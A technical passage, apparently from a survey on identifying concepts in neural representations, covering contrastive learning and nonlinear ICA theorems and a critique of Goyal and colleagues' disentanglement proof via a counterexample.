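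Tests on other tasks are fairer. With 4 to 128 training examples on 113 classification datasets, ConCA features often did better than SAE features, though not by a statistically significant margin. ConCA also did better on nearly all of eight datasets that differed from the training data, for instance through inserted letters or translated text. These results make ConCA a promising alternative to SAEs, but they don't show that its concepts are identified, because the unmixing relies on the same theory of sparse dictionaries, with the same demanding conditions.

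### Concepts that the prediction doesn't use

Prediction has a clear advantage over reconstruction for finding mediators. Suppose the length of a biography doesn't affect the behaviour class. Length then has the same weight for every class, so a prediction bottleneck of the right width drops it, whereas a reconstruction code might keep it.

The same mechanism removes concepts that matter for some other behaviour. Hong gives an extreme example, a hidden state with one part that determines the next token and another that the output layer ignores. The token predictions are perfect whatever the ignored part contains. But some recent reasoning methods feed the hidden state back into the model for several steps without producing a token. Errors in predicting the ignored part then accumulate with every step, and a code learned from next-token probabilities would not reveal them.

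The concepts that a prediction objective finds depend on the chosen behaviour classes. If the classes record only whether a model refuses a request, two requests that it refuses for different reasons can receive the same code. Splitting the refusals into classes by their wording might separate the reasons, but only if the wording depends on the reason.

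## What contrastive learning from paired examples identifies

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on pairs of related examples, such as two paraphrases of one biography, and needs no behaviour classes. How much it identifies depends on how the two examples in a pair differ. Under the pair distribution theorists most often assume, the encoder's output equals the true concepts up to a rotation. Under other distributions, the encoder either separates the concepts completely or recovers only those that never change within a pair, without separating them from each other.

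### The InfoNCE loss

The most common contrastive loss is called InfoNCE. With biographies, one training step could go like this:

1. Take a biography, called the anchor, and paraphrase it. The two texts form a positive pair.
2. Draw M other biographies at random as negatives.
3. Compute a code for each text from its activations, and scale every code to the same length.
4. Take the dot product of the anchor's code with the code of each candidate (the paraphrase and the M negatives), and divide it by a constant T, the temperature.
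5. Turn these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The loss is minus the logarithm of the paraphrase's probability.

In symbols, with ẑ for the anchor's code, ẑ⁺ for the paraphrase's and ẑ⁻ for a negative's,

loss = −log [ exp(ẑ·ẑ⁺/T) / (exp(ẑ·ẑ⁺/T) + Σ_j exp(ẑ·ẑ⁻_j/T)) ].

Suppose T is 0.5, the paraphrase has a dot product of 0.8 with the anchor, and two negatives have dot products of 0.2 and −0.4. Dividing these by T and exponentiating gives 4.95, 1.49 and 0.45, so the paraphrase gets a probability of 0.72 and the loss is 0.33. Training lowers the loss by moving the paraphrase's code towards the anchor's code and the negatives' codes away from the anchor's.

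### The optimum is a density ratio

The best possible scores follow from Bayes' rule. Let p(x′) be the density of a random text x′, and p⁺(x′ | x) its density as a partner of the anchor x. If candidate i is the true partner, the density of the whole set of candidates is p⁺(x_i | x) times the product of p(x_j) over the others. Dividing by the product over all the candidates leaves

r(x, x_i) = p⁺(x_i | x) / p(x_i),

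so the probability that candidate i is the partner is r(x, x_i) / Σ_j r(x, x_j). The softmax produces these probabilities if each score equals log r, plus a constant that may depend on the anchor. An optimal encoder therefore estimates how much more common a text is as the anchor's partner than as a random draw.

This ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on how the activations mix the concepts. Changing variables from concepts to activations multiplies each density by a factor, and the same factor appears in the numerator and the denominator. If the activations determine the concepts, then

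log r = log p⁺(z′ | z) − log p(z′).

The encoder sees only activations, but its scores have to match a function of the concepts.

### Time segments and shuffled pairs

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used this cancellation in one of the first identifiability proofs for nonlinear ICA. Their method cuts a recording into time segments and trains a network with a linear final layer to predict which segment each data point came from. They assume that the sources s_i are independent and that the log density of source i in segment t is λ_i(t)·q(s_i) plus a constant. For example, q(s) = −s²/2 describes a Gaussian source whose variance changes from segment to segment.

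At the optimum, the score of segment t relative to the first segment is a log density ratio, which gives

w_t·ẑ = Σ_i [λ_i(t) − λ_i(1)]·q(s_i) + a constant for segment t.

The proof stacks these equations, one per segment, as for behaviour classes. With n sources and at least n + 1 segments whose λ differences vary independently enough, the values q(s_i) are an affine function of the code. The values q(s_i) are independent and non-Gaussian, so linear ICA can then separate them. In the Gaussian example it returns the square of each source, without the sign. (Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the sign is recoverable in principle, but that the procedure may be very hard to carry out.)

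In a simulation with 20 sources and a nonlinear mixing network, the method's features correlated with the true q(s_i) much more strongly than those of a denoising autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) replaces the segment number with any auxiliary variable u, such as the website a biography came from. A classifier learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled. At the optimum, its log-odds are the same kind of density ratio. If the n sources are independent given u, and at least 2n + 1 values of u (five websites for two concepts) change the sources' distributions in sufficiently different ways, each learned component is an invertible function of one source.

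The theorem excludes some simple cases, including the one with a single function q per source. In that case, a linear mixture remains, as in the 2016 result.

### Recovery up to a rotation

With InfoNCE, the second member of the pair takes the place of the auxiliary variable. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, assume that the concepts z are uniformly distributed on a sphere and that the partner's concepts z⁺ have density proportional to exp(κ z·z⁺). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a Gaussian on a sphere centred at z, and a larger κ means closer pairs. The proof has three steps:

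1. As the number of negatives grows, the loss approaches a cross-entropy, apart from constants. It compares the true distribution of partners with the distribution implied by the code, which is proportional to exp(ẑ·ẑ⁺/T).
2. At the optimum the two distributions agree. If the codes have the right common length r, this means ẑ·ẑ⁺ = r² z·z⁺, so the encoder preserves dot products up to a constant factor.
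3. A map h that preserves dot products in this way must be linear. Let e_i be the unit vector along concept i. The vectors h(e_i) are perpendicular and have length r, and the dot product of h(z) with h(e_i) is r² z_i. Therefore h(z) = Σ_i z_i h(e_i), which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, multiplied by r.

This guarantee is stronger than the affine one from prediction through a bottleneck, because the code also preserves the angles between concept vectors. But rotating all the codes by the same matrix R leaves every dot product in the loss unchanged, since (Rẑ)·(Rẑ⁺) = ẑ·ẑ⁺. A code that mixes two concepts at 45 degrees therefore has the same loss as one that separates them.

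### Pair distributions that remove the rotation

The rotation remains undetermined because the assumed pairs have no preferred axes. Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, show which pairs have preferred axes. They assume that the density of a partner falls exponentially with its distance d(z, z⁺) from the anchor, and that the loss uses the same formula to measure the distance between codes. Two additional learned functions, one for each member of the pair, account for everything that depends on only one member, so the concepts needn't be uniformly distributed or independent.

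Their weak theorem says that for a wide range of distances every optimal encoder is affine. The strong theorem uses the distance

d(z, z⁺) = Σ_i (|z_i − z_i⁺| / σ_i)^β

and says that every optimal encoder recovers the concepts up to order, sign and scale, provided β is positive and not equal to 2. An optimal encoder has to preserve d, and the table shows what a 45-degree rotation does to it when one concept changes by 1 and both σ_i are 1.

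| β | Distance before rotation | Distance after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 |

Rotating the concepts leaves the distance unchanged only when β = 2, the Gaussian case. With β = 1, a large change in one concept is more probable than a change of the same length spread over two, so the pairs can be used to identify the axes. As β approaches 0, most pairs differ in only a few concepts, as methods for sparse unknown differences assume.

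In simulations with ten latent variables, InfoNCE reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.999 for β = 1, even when the variables were correlated. Its lowest MCC was 0.823, for β = 5 and latent values confined to a grid of cubes.

The analyst has to know β, which is a serious requirement because the concepts are hidden. In a simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues with β = 1, the MCC was 0.986 when the loss also used β = 1, and 0.597 when it used β = 2. Such mismatches hardly affected linear recovery. Both theorems of Matthes and colleagues also assume that the concepts vary continuously over a connected region, which excludes a binary gender variable.

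Zimmermann and colleagues tested the difference between linear recovery and separation on 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered images with ten known factors, such as object position and spotlight colour. In the table, R² is the share of the factors' variance that a linear function of the code explains.

| How the two images differ | Space of the code | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian changes in the factors | Box | 0.967 | 0.983 |
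| Gaussian changes in the factors | Unbounded | 0.964 | 0.549 |
| Gaussian changes in the factors | Sphere | 0.657 | 0.424 |
| Standard image augmentations | Sphere | 0.455 | 0.463 |

The first two codes contain almost the same information, but only the first separates the factors. The true factors fill a box, and if that box is rotated it no longer fits the box-shaped code space. The shape of the space therefore determines the axes, which the Gaussian pairs do not. The last row is closest to ordinary practice, and even linear recovery is poor there.

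Natural pairs can also have helpful axes. The MCC was 0.771 with β = 1 and 0.583 with β = 2 on outlines of pedestrians in video, with nearby frames as pairs. The smaller exponent suits this data because most things change little from one frame to the next, while a few change a lot.

### What augmentations leave unchanged

The theorems so far assume that every concept can change within a pair, but augmentations such as paraphrasing often aim to keep some concepts unchanged. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen and colleagues call the unchanged variables content and the changing ones style. They prove that contrastive learning identifies the content as a block, up to an invertible function, and leaves out the style, even when the variables depend on each other statistically and causally.

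The result identifies the block of preserved concepts but not the individual concepts within it. Suppose that paraphrasing changes a biography's length and tone but keeps gender G and occupation level O. Any function of G and O then has the same value for both members of a pair, so an encoder that outputs (O, G) matches the pairs perfectly, and so does one that outputs (O + GO, G + O + GO). Both distinguish all six combinations of gender and occupation, and the pairs give no evidence about which coordinates are right.

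The choice of augmentation also determines which concepts belong to the block. If the paraphrasing also swaps names and pronouns, gender becomes style and the code loses it, even if the model's answer depends on it. If the paraphrasing keeps the person's home town, the town enters the block and may mix with gender. Cao's argument implies that finding the mediators of a behaviour requires pairs chosen with that behaviour in mind, for instance from different behaviour classes.

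### Concepts that vary unevenly

Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, argue that neither picture fits contrastive learning in practice. Cropping an image to a small patch changes some latent variables drastically, blurring changes sharpness moderately, and the class of the object usually survives both. They therefore let each latent variable have its own concentration Λ_i, with partners distributed as

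p⁺(z⁺ | z) ∝ exp(−Σ_i Λ_i (z_i⁺ − z_i)²).

A large concentration Λ_i keeps a variable nearly constant within pairs, like content, and a small one lets it vary widely, like style. Training with the AnInfoNCE loss fits a weight for each dimension of the code along with the encoder. At the optimum, only variables with the same Λ_i can mix, and only by rotation. If all the concentrations differ, the method recovers each variable up to order and sign.

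This is consistent with Matthes and colleagues, even though the exponent is 2, because Rusak and colleagues assume that the concepts and the codes are both on a unit sphere. In an unbounded space, an encoder can stretch each variable until all of them vary equally, rotate the result, and undo the stretching, but the sphere rules out such stretching.

Their analysis also covers hard negatives, which are chosen to resemble the anchor. The density ratio then depends only on Λ⁺ − Λ⁻, the difference between the concentrations for the positive pairs and those for the negatives. If the negatives match the anchor's gender as closely as the positives do, the difference for gender is zero, so the scores carry no information about gender and training does not reward the encoder for representing it.

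In tests on the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AnInfoNCE recovered more of the information that ordinary InfoNCE had dropped, but its code gave lower accuracy in image classification. Rusak and colleagues link this trade-off to the augmentations. Losing some concepts can thus make a code better for classification, so classification accuracy is a poor measure of identification.

### Pairs that never differ in some concept

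*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) calls the rotation theorem's requirement on the pairs a "diversity condition". For almost every anchor, the partner must have a positive probability of falling in any region of concept space that occurs in the data. Paraphrases that never change gender fail this condition, while the von Mises–Fisher distribution meets it because its density is positive everywhere on the sphere.

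Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, a distorted code can have a strictly lower loss than any rotation of the true concepts, even with unlimited negative examples.

For example, suppose four equally common people are placed on a circle, 90 degrees apart, with two women next to each other and two men opposite them. Let T and κ be 1. If a partner always has the anchor's gender, the von Mises–Fisher formula makes the partner the same person with probability 0.73 and the other person of that gender with probability 0.27. A code that preserves the true angles has a loss of 0.90, apart from a constant. Moving the two women to within 46 degrees of each other, and the two men likewise, lowers the loss to 0.80 because it puts more distance between people who never form a pair. Minimising the loss therefore distorts the true angles. Deterministic behaviour classes distort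 a prediction bottleneck for much the same reason. The true ratio is zero for some candidates, and no finite score can match it.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues also propose a corrected loss that accounts for which partners are possible. Rotations of the true concepts minimize this loss, but so do other maps, and the encoder's architecture determines which one it learns. Their synthetic experiments agree with the theory. On CIFAR-10, the architecture mattered more when the augmentations were less varied. This fits the prediction but doesn't test it directly, because nobody knows the true latent variables of those photographs.

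The two results about unchanged concepts are consistent, because von Kügelgen and colleagues guarantee only that the block of these concepts is preserved, and Zaliaduonis and colleagues show that its geometry may be lost.

### Recorded augmentation strengths

If the pairs determine what is identifiable, an analyst could design them for the purpose. Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, lets the augmentations change the factors of interest randomly around a stable mean. Each training example has its own fixed augmentation strengths, which the learner can see. Stronger augmentation makes a factor fluctuate more between views of the same example, following

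log Var(z_j) = b₀_j + b_j·s,

where s is the vector of strengths for the example and b_j, the variance fingerprint, describes how factor j responds to them.

For example, the horizontal and vertical positions of a shape might have variances e^s and e^(2s). Their scaled sum and difference then have covariance (e^s − e^(2s))/2, which is 0 at s = 0 but −2.34 at s = 1. The change in variances reveals the mixing, as it did with the biographies from two websites.

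Smith proves that if all the fingerprints differ, the factors are identifiable up to order, scale and shift. Factors with the same fingerprint can be separated from the other factors but not from each other. Smith assumes that the factors are independent and Gaussian within each example, that their means and strengths vary enough across examples, and that no two latent values produce the same image.

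The main experiment used dSprites, a dataset of simple shape images, with separate augmentations for horizontal position, vertical position and size. The learner was given the strength of each augmentation but not which dimension of its code each should affect. The last column shows how well a nearest-neighbour predictor recovered the factors from the whole code.

| Variation in strength between examples | MCC | R² from the whole code |
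|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.837 | 0.881 |
| 0.2 | 0.928 | 0.877 |
| 0.5 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| 1 | 0.579 | 0.394 |

Moderate variation separated the factors better while hardly changing the total information, as the theory predicts. The failure at 1 may have an ordinary cause, because the average squared shift of the images at that setting was about 7.4 times its value at 0.

Smith's augmentations target factors the researcher already knows, so the method separates those factors but doesn't discover new ones. It would also be hard to apply to text. A program can move a shape by a random distance, but it is less clear what it would mean to make a person's gender fluctuate with a chosen variance.

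### Learning without negatives

Negatives prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same code and so matches all pairs perfectly. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, show that other terms can do the same job. Their objective has two parts:

average log-probability of the pairs of codes + entropy of the codes.

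The first part, alignment, uses an assumed model of how the codes in a pair relate. The second part, entropy, measures how spread out the codes are and is lowest when the code is constant. InfoNCE-style losses use negatives to estimate the entropy from the distances between codes. VICReg, which uses no negatives, in effect estimates it from the codes' covariance matrix. Mikulasch and Zenke also prove that a version that predicts one code from another recovers the latent variables up to an affine map, even if the predictor is nonlinear.

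Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) work in a similar way. They learn to predict the code of one example from the code of a related one, and never reconstruct the example itself. LeJEPA, a recent variant, simply pulls the two codes together while forcing the distribution of all codes towards a standard Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this recovers the concepts up to a rotation if they are independent standard Gaussians and the partner is

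z⁺ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η,

where η is independent standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation within a pair.

Because the codes have fixed variance, reducing the distance between partners is the same as raising their correlation. Any function of Gaussian variables splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree k has correlation ρ^k within pairs. With ρ = 0.9, a linear code has correlation 0.9, a purely quadratic code 0.81 and a purely cubic code 0.73. Any nonlinearity therefore lowers the correlation, so every optimal code is linear. The Gaussian constraint then makes the linear map a rotation or reflection.

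Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. When latent variables are independent, have the same distribution in both members of a pair, and change by additive noise, the optimum is always linear only if the variables are Gaussian. In linear ICA, by contrast, Gaussian sources are the ones that can't be separated.

It also matters that ρ is the same for all concepts. Suppose one concept has a correlation of 0.99 within pairs and another has 0.9. The square of the first has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98. If the code's dimensions only have to be uncorrelated and have variance one, a two-dimensional code does better by keeping the first concept and its square than by keeping both concepts. Uneven variation can remove a concept from the code here as well.

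In simulations, LeJEPA and VICReg both recovered the latent variables with a linear R² above 0.999 in up to 2,048 dimensions. InfoNCE reached only 0.727 at 2,048 dimensions, which Klindt and colleagues attribute to a fixed setting in the loss rather than to a failure of identifiability. On images of a simulated robot arm with two joints, the R² was 0.95 when the joint angles followed the Gaussian model with a high ρ, but never above 0.5 when the images came from the arm's actual movements under a trained controller. Those movements broke several assumptions, including the Gaussian distribution and the equal ρ.

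### Removing the rotation with dependency footprints

Even when the LeJEPA theorem applies, it identifies the concepts only up to a rotation. Rotating the concepts changes neither their distribution nor that of the pairs, so no statistic of the codes can reveal the right axes. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) instead look at how the observed variables depend on each dimension of the code.

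A latent variable's footprint is the set of observed variables it affects. Suppose an object's position affects observed variables 1 and 2, and its colour affects 2 and 3, for a total of four dependencies. If the latent space is rotated by 45 degrees, each new dimension affects all three observed variables, for a total of six. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies.

This recovers every latent variable, up to order and sign, if no two have the same footprint and their effects don't cancel out. Footprints may overlap or even contain each other. For example, lighting that affects every pixel can still be separated from the position of one object. But if two variables have the same footprint, the count doesn't distinguish them from their mixtures.

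In practice, the method works on an encoder that has already been trained. It uses local regression at many points in the data to estimate how the observed variables change with the code. It then finds the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute values of these estimates, which is easier to optimise than the number of nonzero estimates. Training needs no decoder, but the regressions use the original observations.

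On image encoders trained from pixels, DSReg performed as well as the best rotation that Zheng and colleagues could fit with the true labels. In a test with eight latent variables, its score stayed within 0.001 of the label-fitted rotation's as the code widened to 32 dimensions. Principal component analysis and ICA, which use only the codes, left the variables nearly as mixed as before. When pairs of latent variables had identical footprints, DSReg recovered each pair as a block but did not separate its members, as the theory predicts. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

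The footprint condition probably wouldn't hold for a language model if the observed variables were its neurons. Concepts such as gender and occupation level are usually spread over many neurons, so both footprints might cover nearly the whole layer. A rotation would then leave the count unchanged. The sum of absolute values might still favour some rotation, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that it was the right one.

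## Assuming that behaviour can change through one concept at a time

Ordinary contrastive learning often doesn't determine the axes of the code, because its pairs can differ in every concept at once. The axes are determined if two examples differ in exactly one concept and training forces their codes to differ in exactly one dimension. Goyal and colleagues apply this idea to behaviour. They assume that changing one concept is sometimes enough to move a text from one behaviour class to another, and they search for pairs of texts that differ in this way.

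Their proof adapts a theorem about data in which the pairs are known. The original theorem holds under its stated conditions, but the adapted version has a gap because an entangled code can also satisfy the losses it relies on.

### When the pairs are known

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, use the example of an agent that moves balls. The latent variables z are the balls' coordinates, and x is an image of the scene. For each scene, the training data contain one image from before any movement and several from after, each with a different shift:

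z̃_k = z + δ_k.

Every scene undergoes the same set of shifts, but the learning algorithm has no information about which coordinates they change or by how much. It picks a guessed shift δ̂_k for each k and trains the encoder to minimise the average of

‖τ(x̃_k) − τ(x) − δ̂_k‖².

An encoder that outputs zero for every image would reach a loss of zero if all the guesses were zero too. To exclude this solution, the guesses must span all d dimensions of the code.

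Let a be the function that maps the true latent variables to the code, ẑ = a(z). If the loss is zero, a(z + δ_k) = a(z) + δ̂_k for every z, so a has the same slope at z and at z + δ_k. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the true shifts also span d dimensions, a must be affine, so ẑ = Az + b for some invertible matrix A.

The proof needs a regularity condition because the code could otherwise contain a periodic term. With one latent variable and a shift of 1, a(z) = z + 0.1·sin(2πz) also satisfies the equation, since the sine repeats after every step of 1. The condition rules out such functions by assumption. In practice, a second shift of a different length, such as √2, would also rule out this function.

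Now suppose each shift changes only one latent variable and each guess lies along one axis of the code. With two latent variables, let A have the rows (p, q) and (r, s).

1. A shift of the first latent variable by 1 changes the code by A(1, 0) = (p, r), which is the first column of A. This change must lie along one axis, so exactly one of p and r is nonzero.
2. A shift of the second latent variable changes the code by (q, s), so exactly one of q and s is nonzero.
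3. The two nonzero entries can't be in the same row, because both guesses would then lie along the same axis and wouldn't span two dimensions.

Either p and s are the nonzero entries, or q and r are, so each learned dimension is a rescaled version of one latent variable. For gender G and occupation level O, the code (O + G, O − G) changes by (1, −1) when gender goes from 0 to 1, so it fails because both dimensions change. The code (10·O, −3·G) changes by (0, −3), so it passes because only the second dimension changes. The same argument applies in d dimensions, where each column has one nonzero entry and no two of these entries are in the same row.

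*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) had already used sparse changes between paired images to identify latent variables, but it assumed that the variables were independent. Ahuja and colleagues allow the variables to be correlated, as long as they are continuous and can take any combination of values.

### Shifts that move several variables together

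If a shift moves both coordinates of a ball, it changes a block of two latent variables. When the blocks don't overlap, the encoder separates the balls from each other but may mix the x and y coordinates of each ball linearly. The algorithm must also know which shifts act on the same block. (Ahuja and colleagues show that a brute-force search can replace this knowledge, though they call the search intractable.)

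Overlapping blocks give a stronger result. Suppose that some shifts move both coordinates of ball 1, and others move the x coordinates of balls 1 and 2. From the two sets of shifts, the same learned dimension must satisfy

ẑ = a₁x₁ + a₂y₁ + a₃ and ẑ = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃.

These can agree for all positions only if a₂ and b₂ are zero, so only x₁ remains. In general, each overlap and each remainder becomes a separate block. With four latent variables, shifts on the blocks {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1} isolate every variable if the shifts on each block span both of its dimensions, which takes eight shifts instead of four.

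In simulations with 20 latent variables and shifts that each changed one variable, the MCC was 0.99 when every example underwent all 20 shifts. When each example underwent one random shift, the MCC fell to 0.88 for normally distributed variables and 0.82 for uniform ones. On images of two, three and four balls, shifts that each changed one coordinate gave MCCs of 0.994, 0.981 and 0.975.

The image results for blocks were worse, apparently because of the optimisation. Ahuja and colleagues describe encoders that got stuck at a particular wrong solution. When one of n balls moved by c, its predicted position moved by only c/2, and the other balls' predicted positions each moved by c/(2(n − 1)) in the opposite direction. For independent coordinates, this mixture correlates with the true position at √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87 for two, three and four balls. The measured MCCs with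 one set of blocks were 0.710, 0.817 and 0.866. An encoder can therefore have a high MCC even when each predicted position systematically mixes the positions of all the balls.

### Causal differentiating concepts

A collection of ordinary biographies has no "before" and "after", so Goyal and colleagues look for pairs of different texts that happen to differ in one relevant concept. They define that concept by interchange interventions in the high-level model of the behaviour. Concept r is the *causal differentiating concept* between classes k and l if it meets two conditions:

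- **Necessary.** Take any example of class k and any example of class l. Replacing a single concept other than r in the first example with its value from the second never produces class l.
- **Sufficient.** For at least one such pair of examples, replacing concept r does produce class l.

The four income classes meet these conditions. Class A contains the lawyers, B the male accountants, C the female accountants and D the painters.

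| Starting class and target | After swapping gender | After swapping occupation level | Differentiating concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to C, or C to B | Target class | Unchanged | Gender |
| A to D, or D to A | Unchanged | Target class | Occupation level |
| B or C to A or D | B or C | Target class | Occupation level |
| A or D to B | Unchanged | B for men, C for women | Occupation level |
| A or D to C | Unchanged | C for women, B for men | Occupation level |

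The last two rows show why the sufficient condition covers only some pairs. A female lawyer reaches class C if her occupation level changes, but a male lawyer's gender would have to change too.

Goyal and colleagues then assume that every concept is the differentiating concept for at least one pair of classes. Gender is the differentiating concept only for classes B and C. If an analyst merged these into one "medium probability" class, gender would no longer affect the class.

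From these conditions they derive a corollary: for some text in class k and some text in class l,

z_l = z_k + δ_kl,

where δ_kl has a single nonzero entry, at the position of the differentiating concept. The corollary also requires that the swapped combination occurs in the data, which they don't state. Suppose that all the lawyers were men and all the painters women. Giving a lawyer a painter's occupation level produces a male painter, whom the high-level model puts in class D, so both conditions hold. But no biography describes a male painter, so every lawyer differs from every painter in two concepts.

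### The constrained contrastive objective

The encoder is a bottleneck on top of the language model's final layer, and two losses train it. One is the cross-entropy of a log-linear predictor of the behaviour class, which gives Theorem 1, the affine guarantee that prediction through a bottleneck provides under suitable conditions. The other implements the corollary. For each pair of classes, it is

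min over i and j of ‖τ(g(x_l,j)) − τ(g(x_k,i)) − δ̂_kl‖²,

where i runs over texts of class k, j runs over texts of class l, and δ̂_kl is a guessed shift along one axis. Only the best-matching pair of texts counts. Taken together, the guesses for all pairs of classes must span the d dimensions of the code.

The code (10·O, −3·G) maps a female accountant to (20, 0) and a male accountant to (20, −3), so the guess (0, −3) fits classes C and B exactly. It maps a female lawyer to (30, 0) and a female painter to (10, 0), so the guess (−20, 0) fits classes A and D. These two guesses already span both dimensions.

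This objective has little in common with InfoNCE beyond the use of pairs:

- The minimum in the loss selects the pairs, which InfoNCE receives in advance. The members of a pair belong to different behaviour classes, and their codes must differ by a set amount instead of being similar.
- The prediction loss and the span condition prevent collapse, in place of negatives.
- A one-axis shift usually stops being a one-axis shift after a rotation, so this loss can in principle distinguish a code from its rotations, which InfoNCE with dot products can't do.

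Goyal and colleagues describe the method as working without supervision. It needs no labels for gender, occupation or any other concept, but it needs a behaviour class for every text. Clustering can supply these classes, so nobody has to label anything by hand, but the classes still provide information that the activations alone don't. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies restricted labels, matched pairs and ranked pairs as forms of *weak* supervision, and behaviour classes seem most similar to these.

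The income experiment also used concept labels outside training. Goyal and colleagues chose the number and size of the bottleneck's layers by the disentanglement score on validation data, which requires the true gender and occupation labels. They reused these settings in their study of refusals, where such labels don't exist. An analyst studying a new behaviour without labels would have to borrow settings too, and choose the number of concepts.

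### The proof of Theorem 2

Theorem 2 states that an encoder that satisfies both losses recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling, if the behaviour is log-linear in the concepts and every concept differentiates some pair of classes. The proof has five steps.

1. Theorem 1 gives ẑ = Az + b.
2. Take a concept r and the classes k and l that it differentiates. By the corollary, there are texts i\* in class k and j\* in class l whose true concepts differ only in r, by some amount β.
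3. Training has matched j\* with some text i of class k, so that their codes differ by an amount γ along a single axis s. If i has the same concepts as i\*, then γe_s = βAe_r, where e_r and e_s are unit vectors along r and s. Column r of A therefore has one nonzero entry, in row s. This is the argument of Ahuja and colleagues.
4. If i has different concepts from i\*, A could still mix the concepts. The proof then considers a text j in class l that differs from i\* in r and in another concept u, by amounts that cancel out in dimension s of the code. Texts i\* and j have the same value in dimension s but belong to different classes. The proof calls this a contradiction, because a change of class should require a change in the differentiating concept.
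5. Since the shifts span d dimensions, the columns have their nonzero entries in different rows, so A is a scaled permutation.

Ahuja and colleagues don't need step 4, because they know which images belong together. Step 4 applies the necessary condition to the learned dimension s, but Goyal and colleagues assume this condition only for the true concepts, and neither loss imposes it on the code.

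### A rotated code that satisfies both losses

A small counterexample, which is not in the paper by Goyal and colleagues, shows that the gap matters. Take two standard Gaussian concepts and three classes with weights (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the case in which a rotated code predicted the behaviour as well as the true concepts did. Let the predictor learn from the exact class probabilities, and assign each text to its most probable class:

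- class 0 if z₁ and z₂ are both negative;
- class 1 if z₁ is positive and larger than z₂;
- class 2 if z₂ is positive and larger than z₁.

The behaviour is log-linear by construction. Concept z₁ differentiates classes 0 and 1, because changing z₁ alone can move a text from class 0 to class 1, while no change to z₂ can do so as long as z₁ stays negative. Likewise, z₂ differentiates classes 0 and 2. Both assumptions of Theorem 2 therefore hold.

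Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that ẑ = ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2). The prediction loss stays the same. The contrastive loss can also reach zero, because each pair of classes contains texts whose rotated codes differ along one axis:

| Classes | True concepts | Rotated codes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (−0.5, −1.5) to (0.5, −0.5) | (0.71, −1.41) to (0.71, 0) | (0, 1.41) |
| 0 to 2 | (−1.5, −0.5) to (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.71, −1.41) to (−0.71, 0) | (0, 1.41) |
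| 1 to 2 | (0.5, −0.5) to (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0) to (−0.71, 0) | (−1.41, 0) |

The shifts span both dimensions, so the rotated code meets every requirement of the objective as printed. This is to be expected with continuous concepts, because each class fills a whole region and the minimum over pairs needs only one suitable pair from any two regions.

The rotated code violates the necessary condition. The texts (−0.5, −0.5) in class 0 and (1, −2) in class 1 have rotated codes (0, −0.71) and (2.12, −0.71). They agree in the second dimension, which is supposed to differentiate their classes. An extra loss term that penalises such agreement would exclude this rotation.

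But the theorem would still fail, because a different entangled code, v = (z₁, z₁ − z₂), also satisfies the necessary condition. The behaviour is log-linear in v, since z₁ = v₁ and z₂ = v₁ − v₂. As before, v₁ differentiates classes 0 and 1. v₂ differentiates classes 1 and 2, because a text can't move between them unless v₂ changes sign, and changing v₂ alone is sometimes enough. So v satisfies both assumptions just as z does, with the same texts, classes and probabilities, and no loss computed from these data could show which is the true set of concepts.

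The straight boundaries z₁ = 0, z₂ = 0 and z₁ = z₂ separate the three classes, and any two of them can define the axes. To exclude v, Theorem 2 would need a stronger assumption than one differentiated pair of classes per concept.

One possible source of such an assumption is *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022), which Goyal and colleagues cite as motivation. It assumes sparsity in the predictor's weights instead of in the shifts. If a task depends on z₁ alone, its weights are (1, 0) for the true code but (0.71, 0.71) for the rotated one, so allowing only one nonzero weight favours the true code. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling, given infinitely many tasks that each depend on only some of the concepts and whose weights vary sufficiently.

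If we treat the three pairs of classes as three tasks, the weights for z and the weights for v each have four nonzero entries in total, so sparsity doesn't help us choose between z and v. It might if we included more behaviours. For example, an analyst could train one encoder on a model's answers to several questions about the same biographies.

### The income classes are more favourable

In the income example, the printed loss excludes every entangled affine code if it covers all six pairs of classes. An affine code has two directions in concept space along which only one learned dimension changes. Each pair of classes needs two people who differ along one of those directions.

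- Male and female accountants differ only in gender, so one direction must be pure gender.
- A painter and an accountant always differ in occupation level, so these pairs need the other direction. From painters to female accountants, the possible changes in (G, O) are (0, 1) and (−1, 1). From painters to male accountants, they are (0, 1) and (1, 1). The only direction on both lists is (0, 1), which is pure occupation level.

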